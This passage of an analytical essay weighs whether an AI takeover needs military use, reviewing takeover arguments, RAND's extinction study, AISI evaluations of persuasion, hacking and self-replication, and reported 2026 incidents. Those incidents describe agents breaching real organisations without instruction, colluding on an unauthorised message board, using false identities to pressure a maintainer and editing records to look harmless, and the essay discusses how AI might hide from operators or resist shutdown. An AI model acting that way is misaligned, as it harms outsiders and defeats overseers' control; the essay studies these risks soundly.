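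Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in July 2023. They point out that AI systems cannot maintain themselves and depend on people to mine and ship metals, build power stations and chip factories, and lay cables. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity, which it would need as much as people need oxygen-producing plants. It could safely get rid of humans only after machines had taken over the entire supply chain, which the writers thought unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software.

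This is a strong objection to any scenario in which an AI system kills everyone soon after it escapes, but a much weaker one to scenarios in which people are disempowered. A system that depended on human miners and engineers would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but it could still take away their control over the future. It might also keep them only until it had built machines to replace them.

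### Switching it off

An AI system runs on computers that people own, so the obvious response to a dangerous one is to turn it off. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, was confident that humans would notice an AI system trying to wipe them out and would switch off the computers (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). By 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk, although he worried more about malicious people than about a superintelligence.

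Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder. If everyone realised that the AI systems were hostile, governments could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. The systems would therefore have to avoid open conflict until they were ready. Besides recruiting allies, they might find security holes in their own company's servers and use "fakery" to appear to be working on the company's projects while pursuing their own. Even if somebody discovered a headquarters, its owner on paper would be human and the extent of the threat might remain unclear. By then, the systems might also have enough allies and weapons there that governments would hesitate to attack it.

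Karnofsky adds that a huge population of AI systems could fit into a relatively small space, perhaps underground. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI ran its 7 million digital workers on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 15 workers to a chip. OpenAI's data centres used roughly 1.1 kilowatts per chip at the end of 2025, so 7 million workers would need over 500 megawatts, about as much as 400,000 American homes. Ten thousand workers would need about 700 chips and as much electricity as 600 homes, and an ordinary company could rent that many chips without attracting attention. The true figures could easily be ten times higher or lower, but these rough estimates suggest that a huge population could not stay hidden. A hidden group would have to succeed while it was small, or do most of its work on computers that people believed were working for them.

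Swoboda and colleagues give two further reasons why the off switch might fail. A superintelligence could store copies of itself in many places. It could also become so involved in power grids, finance and communications that shutting it down would disrupt all of society. In that case, people might know exactly where the computers are and still decide that the disruption would be too great to turn them off.

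### Rival AI systems

If many companies and governments have AI, their systems might keep one another in check. Bostrom's scenario excludes this possibility by assuming that the superintelligence has no peers. The current distribution of computing power makes that assumption look doubtful. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If human-level AI arrived under those conditions, the first developer's system would not have most of the hardware, and rival developers might soon have systems of their own.

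Karnofsky replies that a balance of power would not help if the AI systems cooperated with each other against humans. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AI systems compared with that of people. This is correct, but it assumes that the AI systems would cooperate, and the objection is that they would not. He says openly that his essay starts from the premise that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity.

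There is some reason to take the premise seriously, since copies of one model would share any flaw from its training, and competitors might copy a successful design along with its flaws. But systems with the same flaw would not necessarily pursue the same outcome. Two trading programs that both pursue profit by any means would still be competitors, and one might gain by exposing the other. Systems with different goals would also need to find each other, agree on how to divide the gains and trust each other to keep the agreement, all without alerting their operators. Karnofsky addresses only communication, the least of these difficulties, saying that the systems would have many ways to do it, such as email.

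Rivalry could also make a takeover easier. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* predicts that the United States and China will compete for human-level AI and protect their research in hardened sites with their own power supplies. An AI system inside such a site would already have the headquarters that Karnofsky's systems have to acquire through human allies. A military programme would then help with the takeover even if it never gave the system a weapon.

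### Checkpoints

If a system had to pass through all these stages, people would have many chances to intervene, which Richards and colleagues call checkpoints. Each major step towards a fully automated economy is a checkpoint because people have to decide to take it, and so is each new data centre, since "data centers do not build themselves." A superintelligence could kill large numbers of people if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, but governments would have to build such weapons first and the public could try to stop them. Because a system might also manipulate people into building power stations or using weapons for it, the essay recommends the same defences that people use against phishing, namely training and better software.

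Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints that come before anyone builds a superintelligence from those that come after, and they have little faith in the later ones. Richards and colleagues assume that people would have to give the system resources or access to weapons. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it could earn money on financial markets, influence public opinion and break into military networks without permission. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which defends a similar view.) Their reply is convincing for a system with the superpowers Bostrom describes. It is less convincing for systems with roughly human abilities, since skilled criminals and spies already steal money and break into networks without taking over the world. Karnofsky would answer that 300 million such systems could work together, far more than any criminal or spy could recruit.

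Swoboda and colleagues thought the most promising checkpoint was the decision whether to build a superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one." To follow it, developers would have to recognise that they were about to create something dangerous, and then everyone capable of creating it would have to hold back. Swoboda and colleagues doubted both. AI models had repeatedly shown abilities that their developers had not predicted, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. The failure of that proposal shows how hard it is to get competitors to stop over a possible danger. It is a poorer guide to what they would do after a serious attack by an AI system, when the evidence of danger would be stronger and governments could force them to stop.

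Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people often go quickly from peace to open fighting once they see a chance to win. However, revolutionaries can usually find weapons in their own country. A group of AI systems without an army would have to buy, build or steal weapons, and each attempt could make someone suspicious.

The premise that humans might not stop the system in time is therefore the weakest of the four. Bostrom makes it plausible by giving his system more ability than the rest of the world combined, and Karnofsky does so by assuming that AI systems everywhere join forces. Without one of these assumptions, a takeover would require developers, banks, police forces and rival companies to keep missing the danger, or failing to act on it, until the system had built up physical power. That is possible, especially if people depended on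 the system and did not want to know about the danger, but neither writer shows that it is likely.

Rejecting this premise gives someone a reason to think that an AI takeover is improbable, but not that it depends on military use. To think that, they would have to believe that humans would always stop a system that began without an army's weapons, but might fail to stop one that already had them. Richards and colleagues come fairly close to this view when they name autonomous weapons of mass destruction as one of the few ways a superintelligence could kill on a large scale. Yet they also accept that it might decide to kill people once the whole economy ran without people. Ordinary companies could build that economy without military help.

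## Evidence that AI can gain money, allies and access

Bostrom and Karnofsky were writing about systems that nobody had built, so they argued from analogies and assumptions. Researchers can now measure some of the relevant abilities in commercial models, such as changing people's minds, raising money and breaking into computer networks, though they cannot test a takeover. Their results bear mainly on the premise that a capable system could acquire power online.

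The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates leading models, did much of the testing. The models are general-purpose products from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. No armed force took part, with one disputed exception involving US intelligence agencies.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which supported the project.

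In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software chose at random whether the persuader was a person or an AI model, and nobody told the participants which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is how much further their participants moved than the control group did. AI moved people further than every group of humans:

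| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals themselves and had each done about eight hours of paid research. The most persuasive could win £1,000, and all earned more the better they did against the AI. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% in the groups that talked to humans.

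The AI won largely because it wrote so much. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool for studying the AI that had beaten them, but they still lost. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

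Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up. This is worrying for elections, but it is rather different from the superhuman persuasion in some takeover stories, where a system finds exactly the right words to make its keeper let it out. These models instead made many claims, and could make them to many people at once.

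Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An AI system would therefore have to talk to people repeatedly to keep their support. Popular chatbots could do this, since hundreds of millions of people use them every week, but the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

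A larger limitation is that the experiments did not test whether AI can recruit an ally. Participants only had to change a rating, and they lost nothing by doing so. Someone who helps an AI system escape from its developer might lose a job or go to prison. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments measure what the models can do when asked, not what they would try on their own.

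### Money and hired help

In the fourth experiment, participants talked for about ten minutes with either Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new £1 bonus and found no remaining effect from either.

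If each conversation raised 21.3 pence, it would take about 4.7 million conversations to raise £1 million. At ten minutes each, one person would have to talk without a break for almost 90 years, while 100,000 copies of a model could finish in under eight hours. Karnofsky's argument from numbers relies on this kind of advantage. But the copies would also need 4.7 million people willing to listen. The participants were willing because Hackenburg and colleagues paid them about £12 an hour, or £2 for a ten-minute conversation that raised 21 pence.

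The participants were also giving away money they had only just received, to a charity they had probably heard of, through a payment system that people ran. To keep money for itself, an AI system would need an account. In AISI's early tests of whether models could obtain resources, the models could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled with the identity checks that financial firms make on new customers. A human accomplice could open the account instead, but the system would then have to rely on the accomplice to handle the money. There is therefore much less evidence that AI systems can earn and keep money than that they can persuade people.

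If a system did manage to hire people, they might not need to be experts. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. In Yudkowsky's scenario, finding a gullible helper was easy and the science was hard, but AISI's result suggests that a model can supply some of the science too. However, the people in the study were volunteers who knew what they were working on. A system that hired someone to make a pathogen unwittingly would have to hide the purpose of the work while explaining it well enough for a beginner to succeed.

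### Hacking

AISI tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over entirely. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly.

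AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs.

With only ten runs, a model that finishes three could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that finishes six could have a rate from about 26% to 88% (95% confidence intervals). The tests therefore show clearly that several models can complete a long attack, but they are poor evidence that one model is better than another.

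The more important limitation is that the ranges had no security staff responding to the attack and no monitoring to detect it, so a model did not have to avoid detection. The takeover argument depends on a system staying hidden long enough to build up money and allies. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences, which will be much more informative.

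Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos had broken into almost all of America's classified systems in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Andrea Miotti, who runs a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote in an essay for Persuasion (2026) that Rudd had "confirmed" the claim, but it came from Warner, not directly from Rudd.

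An unnamed official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours when Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested it together, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, said it would be a mistake to take Warner's remark literally and regretted not adding caveats.

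The official's version is still impressive, but it describes an invited search for flaws in which people chose the targets and may have supplied other tools. It also fits poorly as evidence for a route to catastrophe that avoids armed forces, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. If the agency used Mythos to test its own networks, that was a military application of a commercial model.

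Defenders can use the same skill. Anthropic gave Mythos to technology companies so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. When the US government restricted access to the model, more than 100 cybersecurity experts objected that this took a good tool away from defenders. They also wrote that Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks" and that many of the experts regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. If they are right, an AI system searching for weaknesses would be competing with defenders using many other systems to fix them. It would probably still find some, because organisations are often slow to repair known flaws, but it is much less clear whether it could keep any access it gained for months.

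### Self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to stop than one that runs only on its developer's servers, which is fairly easy to switch off. AISI therefore treats self-replication as an early warning sign for loss of control. Its RepliBench tests cover four things a model would have to do: obtain money and other resources, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), set up copies on new machines, and keep those copies running.

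AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report found that success rates on simplified tasks of this kind had risen from under 5% to over 60%. Models were becoming better at long tasks generally. By 2025, they succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

AISI's tests are better at ruling out self-replication than at showing that a model can do it. AISI often replaced payment companies and cloud providers with simulated versions, and it cautions that models have improved "only in controlled, simplified environments". The tests also examine the parts of self-replication separately. AISI explains that a model that cannot do all the parts probably cannot replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

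High scores on the separate parts can make a model seem more likely to succeed at the whole than it is. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success in each of the four areas, the chances are independent, and it gets only one attempt. Its chance of succeeding in all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. Real attempts might go better, because a model could try again after a failure, or worse, because the failure might alert somebody.

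Even if an AI managed to copy itself, the copy would need hardware to run on. An ordinary computer virus can run on almost any laptop, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that each running copy of a leading model needs a few dozen specialised chips. Someone would have to keep paying for those chips, or their owner would have to not notice that the copy was using them. Self-replication therefore depends on the ability to get money or stay hidden, and the evidence that AI can do either is weak.

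### What happened outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all dealt with cases in which AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests. An agent here is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, with little or no human guidance.

The largest case was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had been taking part in an internal evaluation of hacking skills. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) stressed in a statement on 4 August that the models had compromised another organisation's network without being instructed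 to.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation would score them.

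This is relevant to a weak point in Karnofsky's argument, the assumption that AI systems would cooperate against people. Hundreds of agents did cooperate against an outside company, and they found a way to communicate that their developer had not provided. But they shared a task and a developer, so their behaviour is much better evidence that agents with shared aims will work together than that systems from rival companies would. About 500 agents also stayed out of the attack, although nothing suggests that they warned anyone.

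Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, in which Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model broke into three real organisations. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

The third case is the best documented because AISI published a detailed account of its own mistakes. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it had run hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, with live internet access and with the developers' usual filters against misuse switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test, some aimed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

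In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files to other people, and one recipient who suspected a trick opened the code in a secure environment. AISI found no evidence that anyone suffered harm.

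Another agent left public messages offering to work with agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials for them to reuse. Later agents found and used these, which makes the raw numbers hard to interpret. Agents went out of bounds in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, but most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, so these are not nine independent cases. The public versions come with filters, so the figures also don't predict how often those versions would behave this way.

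The maintainer's refusal also suggests that the results of the persuasion experiments may not carry over to people who are on guard. The models in those experiments moved the average participant's view of a policy by about 13 points. Mythos 5, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not test, failed to persuade one careful person who had a specific reason to be suspicious. Many of the people an AI system would need to get past, such as bank compliance officers and network administrators, are more like the maintainer than the participants. But the system could approach thousands of them and might need only a few to make a mistake. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

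### How much the incidents reveal about motives

All three organisations were testing how well the agents could hack, and CyberScoop observed that the agents in each case were trying to solve a challenge. AISI's badly written instructions made matters worse by sometimes leading an agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary.

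These are good reasons to doubt that the agents wanted power, but the concern remains because instrumental convergence requires only that a system have a goal that power would help it reach. AISI's agents sought accounts, accomplices and secrecy to solve a hacking puzzle, which is a small example of the predicted pattern. In some runs they did so even though they already had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

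No agent tried to break out of AISI's test environment or attack its internal systems, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. AISI also could not tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that mistakes a real person for part of a test may be dangerous, but its behaviour is not evidence that it is plotting against humanity. The incidents therefore support the claim that agents will sometimes seize access nobody offered them, but give much less support to the claim that a system would pursue power patiently over months or years, as in Bostrom's and Karnofsky's accounts.

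### Access without lasting power

The agents kept what they gained only briefly. AISI cut its agents off within an hour of the first alert, after about three days of activity. OpenAI took longer, and its case is more troubling because the victim discovered the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Still, there is no known case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI system gained lasting power over people.

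That record is only partly reassuring, because a system that hid successfully would not appear in an incident report. But hiding becomes harder as a takeover plan progresses. A few stolen passwords can go unnoticed for months, while a growing business eventually attracts tax inspectors, competitors and lawsuits. The absence of known cases is therefore strong evidence that no agent has built anything like Karnofsky's headquarters on a large scale, but only weak evidence that no agent holds stolen access somewhere.

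Commercial models persuaded strangers, raised donations and broke into real organisations without any army's weapons or software. There is therefore now some evidence, not only speculation, for the early part of a non-military takeover. But to disprove the claim that military use is necessary, a case would have to continue to a permanent loss of control, and these cases end soon after the first break-in. In the AISI case, the agents couldn't prevent staff from stopping the runs and isolating the machines, and they lost everything as soon as that happened.

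## Whether ending human control takes force

An AI system that had collected money, accomplices and stolen passwords would still need a way to end human control. It might kill everyone, force people to obey, or become so central to society that nobody could take power back from it. These outcomes require very different amounts of force. Killing everyone would take the most, and researchers at RAND concluded that even the world's entire nuclear arsenal would probably not cause human extinction.

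### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The RAND Corporation is an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. In May 2025 it published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, so they tried to construct one. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. They looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

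In the nuclear scenario, an AI system somehow launches all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries own. Vermeer expects the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to be cataclysmic but to leave survivors who could rebuild the population. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if they exploded over the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer's view agrees with the experts cited by Vold and Harris, and counts against Tse's example of extinction through nuclear winter and starvation.

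The team took pandemics more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving only 4,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion people would require killing about 99.99995% of them. He thinks a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but it would be hard to reach people who had isolated themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the full report, is more guarded. It reports that the team could not determine whether such a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

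Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of these gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers call this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but they found it unclear how AI would help to bring it about. Their best candidate for a refutation therefore shows that deliberate extinction is physically possible, but is little evidence that AI would cause it.

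The team concluded that an AI system would need four capabilities to cause extinction:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles.
3. It would have to persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep running without people to maintain it, because it would still have survivors to find after society had collapsed.

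Vermeer says an attempt would fail if any of the four capabilities were missing, and that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The most doubtful of RAND's requirements is that the system have extinction as an objective. In Bostrom's scenario, a system covers the Earth with factories and power stations, and people die because they are in the way. The system would not be aiming for extinction, any more than a construction company aims to kill the ants on a building site. The requirement may hold for pandemics and greenhouse gases, where somebody would have to pursue the last survivors or hide the manufacturing for years, but the RAND team did not show that it holds for every way people could die.

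Three scenarios are also too few to prove that no extinction scenario exists. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on these risks, objected that a superintelligent system would have no reason to limit itself to three methods chosen by people. This is true, but as hard to test as Bostrom's similar warning about his own takeover story. RAND's work is more useful as a comparison between the three dangers than as a judgement on AI as a whole. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, is similarly cautious, concluding that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out.

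Nuclear war is the only one of the three scenarios that relies on weapons armed forces already own, and RAND judged it the least able to cause extinction. The other two could be carried out using civilian laboratories and chemical plants, so a government that removed machine learning from its armed forces would not prevent either.

Military arsenals could still contribute to an extinction that began another way. The report notes that a pathogen would not need to be so lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. Survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. This may explain why Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons to lower extinction risk, although his team did not think they could cause extinction alone. He also recommends restrictions on heat-trapping chemicals, better surveillance for pandemics,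 and research on AI safety. He opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

### Control without mass killing

The Observatory mainly objected that RAND had studied the wrong outcome. People who seize power rarely kill all their subjects, because they only need to show enough strength and destroy enough of their opponents' ability to resist. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 7,800 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants. The country then surrendered because further resistance seemed pointless. An AI system that gained control in this way could kill everyone later, by any method and without a deadline.

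The Observatory is right that control and extinction have very different thresholds. If the whole world surrendered after losing the same share of its population as the Netherlands did, a conqueror would have to kill about a million people out of 8.2 billion. RAND deliberately excluded any outcome that left survivors, so its findings are not evidence against this kind of takeover, which would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

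But the example is much weaker evidence that a conqueror can manage without an army. German troops had invaded the Netherlands four days before the bombing, and the Dutch had good reason to expect Germany to bomb other cities. The 1,150 deaths also exclude the soldiers who had already died in the fighting. Rotterdam suggests that a conqueror can kill fewer people, but not that it needs fewer troops and bombers to make its threat believable. An AI system with no forces of its own would need another threat that governments took just as seriously.

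It would also have to get many governments to surrender. The Dutch commander could order his army to stop fighting, but nobody can give that order for the whole world, and some of the governments that fought on would have nuclear weapons. The German occupation also ended after five years because outside armies defeated Germany. A system that ruled every country would face no outside army, though it would have to prevent a successful revolt for as long as humanity existed. The Observatory expects that humans would probably not regain control once they lost it, but the Dutch case cannot support that part of its argument.

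The Observatory adds that an AI system might hardly need threats, because it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media or hire people with stolen money. This would be an alternative to using an army, but the experiments on AI persuasion and hacking have not shown capabilities close to what it would require.

In the online essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an AI system also gains control well before any killing. Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged an Iranian nuclear plant while showing technicians false readings. The essay argues that a superhuman AI system would only have to defeat governments, armies and other large organisations, after which individuals could offer almost no resistance. The hard part would then be automating the economy, because the system would depend on human labour until it had done so, as Richards and colleagues also pointed out. RAND's requirement that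 a system survive without maintainers reflects the same problem.

In the essay's scenario, companies deploy robots because they are profitable, and rival countries then use them in their armies as well as their factories. By then machines do everything, so killing people is fairly simple. One reader replied that the essay concedes the case for regulating how people use AI instead of how intelligent it is, because the system still needs robot factories, drones and laboratories, and people who kept control of those could prevent the killing. The reply is sensible, but most factories, robots and laboratories are civilian, so following it would mean supervising a large part of the economy, mostly outside the armed forces.

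### Weapons as a result of an AI system's rise

The need for a credible threat suggests that an AI system might seek weapons even if it began without any. In their 2018 book chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that it almost inevitably would. They extend the instrumental convergence thesis by adding military power to the list of things that help with almost any goal.

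The argument starts with a self-improving system whose goals have no limit in space or time, or at least cover the whole Earth. Others could stop it from reaching those goals. Its creators might switch it off, states might attack it, and competing researchers might build another system with different goals. Being able to defeat all of these rivals would help the system reach its goals, so it would acquire the means to do so.

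Turchin and Denkenberger think this applies even to a benevolent system. To protect everyone from other AI systems, it would have to reach everyone, and some governments would obstruct it. They compare such a system to communism, whose supporters promised better lives for workers and ended up building enormous arsenals. Foreseeing this danger might lead a superintelligent system to restrain itself, but they argue that foresight is not enough when there are several rivals. Scientists' warnings in 1945 did not prevent a nuclear arms race.

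In this account, the system gains weapons as a result of its rise and does not need them beforehand. It could begin in a company with no military customers. None of the premises depends on military use of machine learning, so the argument would be just as strong if every army stopped using it.

Their conclusion is less dramatic than the title suggests, because they define militarization very broadly. The definition includes any instrument that can "kill the opponent or change his will without negotiations", together with strategic preparations for winning. Hacking and propaganda would qualify. By that definition, nearly every AI takeover is military, even one without armed force or deaths.

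How violent the takeover would be depends on the system's lead over its rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger think that a system with very advanced technology could probably dominate the world without killing anyone, while one with a small lead would have to use cruder and more destructive means. To illustrate how small the lead could be, they imagine 1,000 teams succeeding at random times during one year. The first two successes would come about eight hours apart. They admit that 1,000 is too high because most AI teams were not trying to build general intelligence. With five teams, the average gap would be two months, and a system that improved quickly might gain a decisive advantage in that time.

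A system might also do better by trading than by fighting. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which rational agents cooperate only while they gain more that way than they could take by force. A system that could buy computers and electricity cheaply would have little reason to risk a war for them. Military power is therefore less inevitable than Turchin and Denkenberger claim, at least early on. The same model offers little reassurance about later stages, because a system would gain less from continuing to pay as it grew stronger.

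The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reportedly thinks an AI system is unlikely to build its own military infrastructure, because doing so would attract attention. He thinks it would probably seize existing nuclear weapons or develop something small. In the first case, today's arsenals would make it easier for the system to end human control, even if no armed force had ever used machine learning. RAND's findings suggest that nuclear weapons would be more useful for threatening people than for killing everyone.

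The argument assumes that the system improves itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) thinks this is less likely than most people assume, because an AI system capable of self-improvement would have reason to fear a more capable successor, for much the same reasons that people fear more capable AI. Turchin and Denkenberger also noticed that a parent system testing an improved copy of itself might be unable to shut the copy down if the test went badly. They expected the parent to look for a way to control its successors, whereas Salib expects it to hesitate. If he is right, an AI system is less likely to gain the huge lead that would make a bloodless takeover possible. But a system that hesitated would be at a disadvantage if a rival went ahead, so his argument is weaker in a world with many competing systems.

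Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI system would have a much easier start if its owners helped it to gain power, and that the owners most likely to want this are "military or military-oriented". The system might turn on them only after they had won together. A system that rebelled against its creators from the start would have to escape and improve itself at the same time, with its own developers among its enemies. On this view, a takeover would most probably begin in a military project, but military use is a risk factor rather than a necessary condition, because a civilian system could still attempt a takeover under worse conditions.

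### Losing influence without an attack

In all these scenarios, an AI system overpowers its opponents or makes them give in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which people lose control without any attack or any AI system planning to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people's interests as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought. A government whose citizens are too sick to work loses tax revenue, and a company whose employees all quit has to close. They think people underestimate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI replaced human workers, it would remove the dependence and also weaken deliberate steering.

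The economy is the clearest case of how people could lose control without force. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. People have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI could do almost every job better and more cheaply, a company that kept human employees, or insisted that people check every AI decision, would lose customers to competitors that did neither. Investors would move their money to companies that used AI. Fewer people would train for occupations they expected to disappear, which would make replacing workers even more attractive.

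Wages might rise early in this process. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while there are still tasks that only people can do, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable but matter less and less. If the economy grew tenfold while household spending only doubled, households' share of the economy would fall from 70% to 14%, and businesses would have much less reason to care what households want. In the absolute case, people cannot meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and producers stop supplying goods that only people use, so people could starve without anyone attacking them.

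Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so a harmful ideology could outlast the people it ruined. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because machines could reproduce it so easily.

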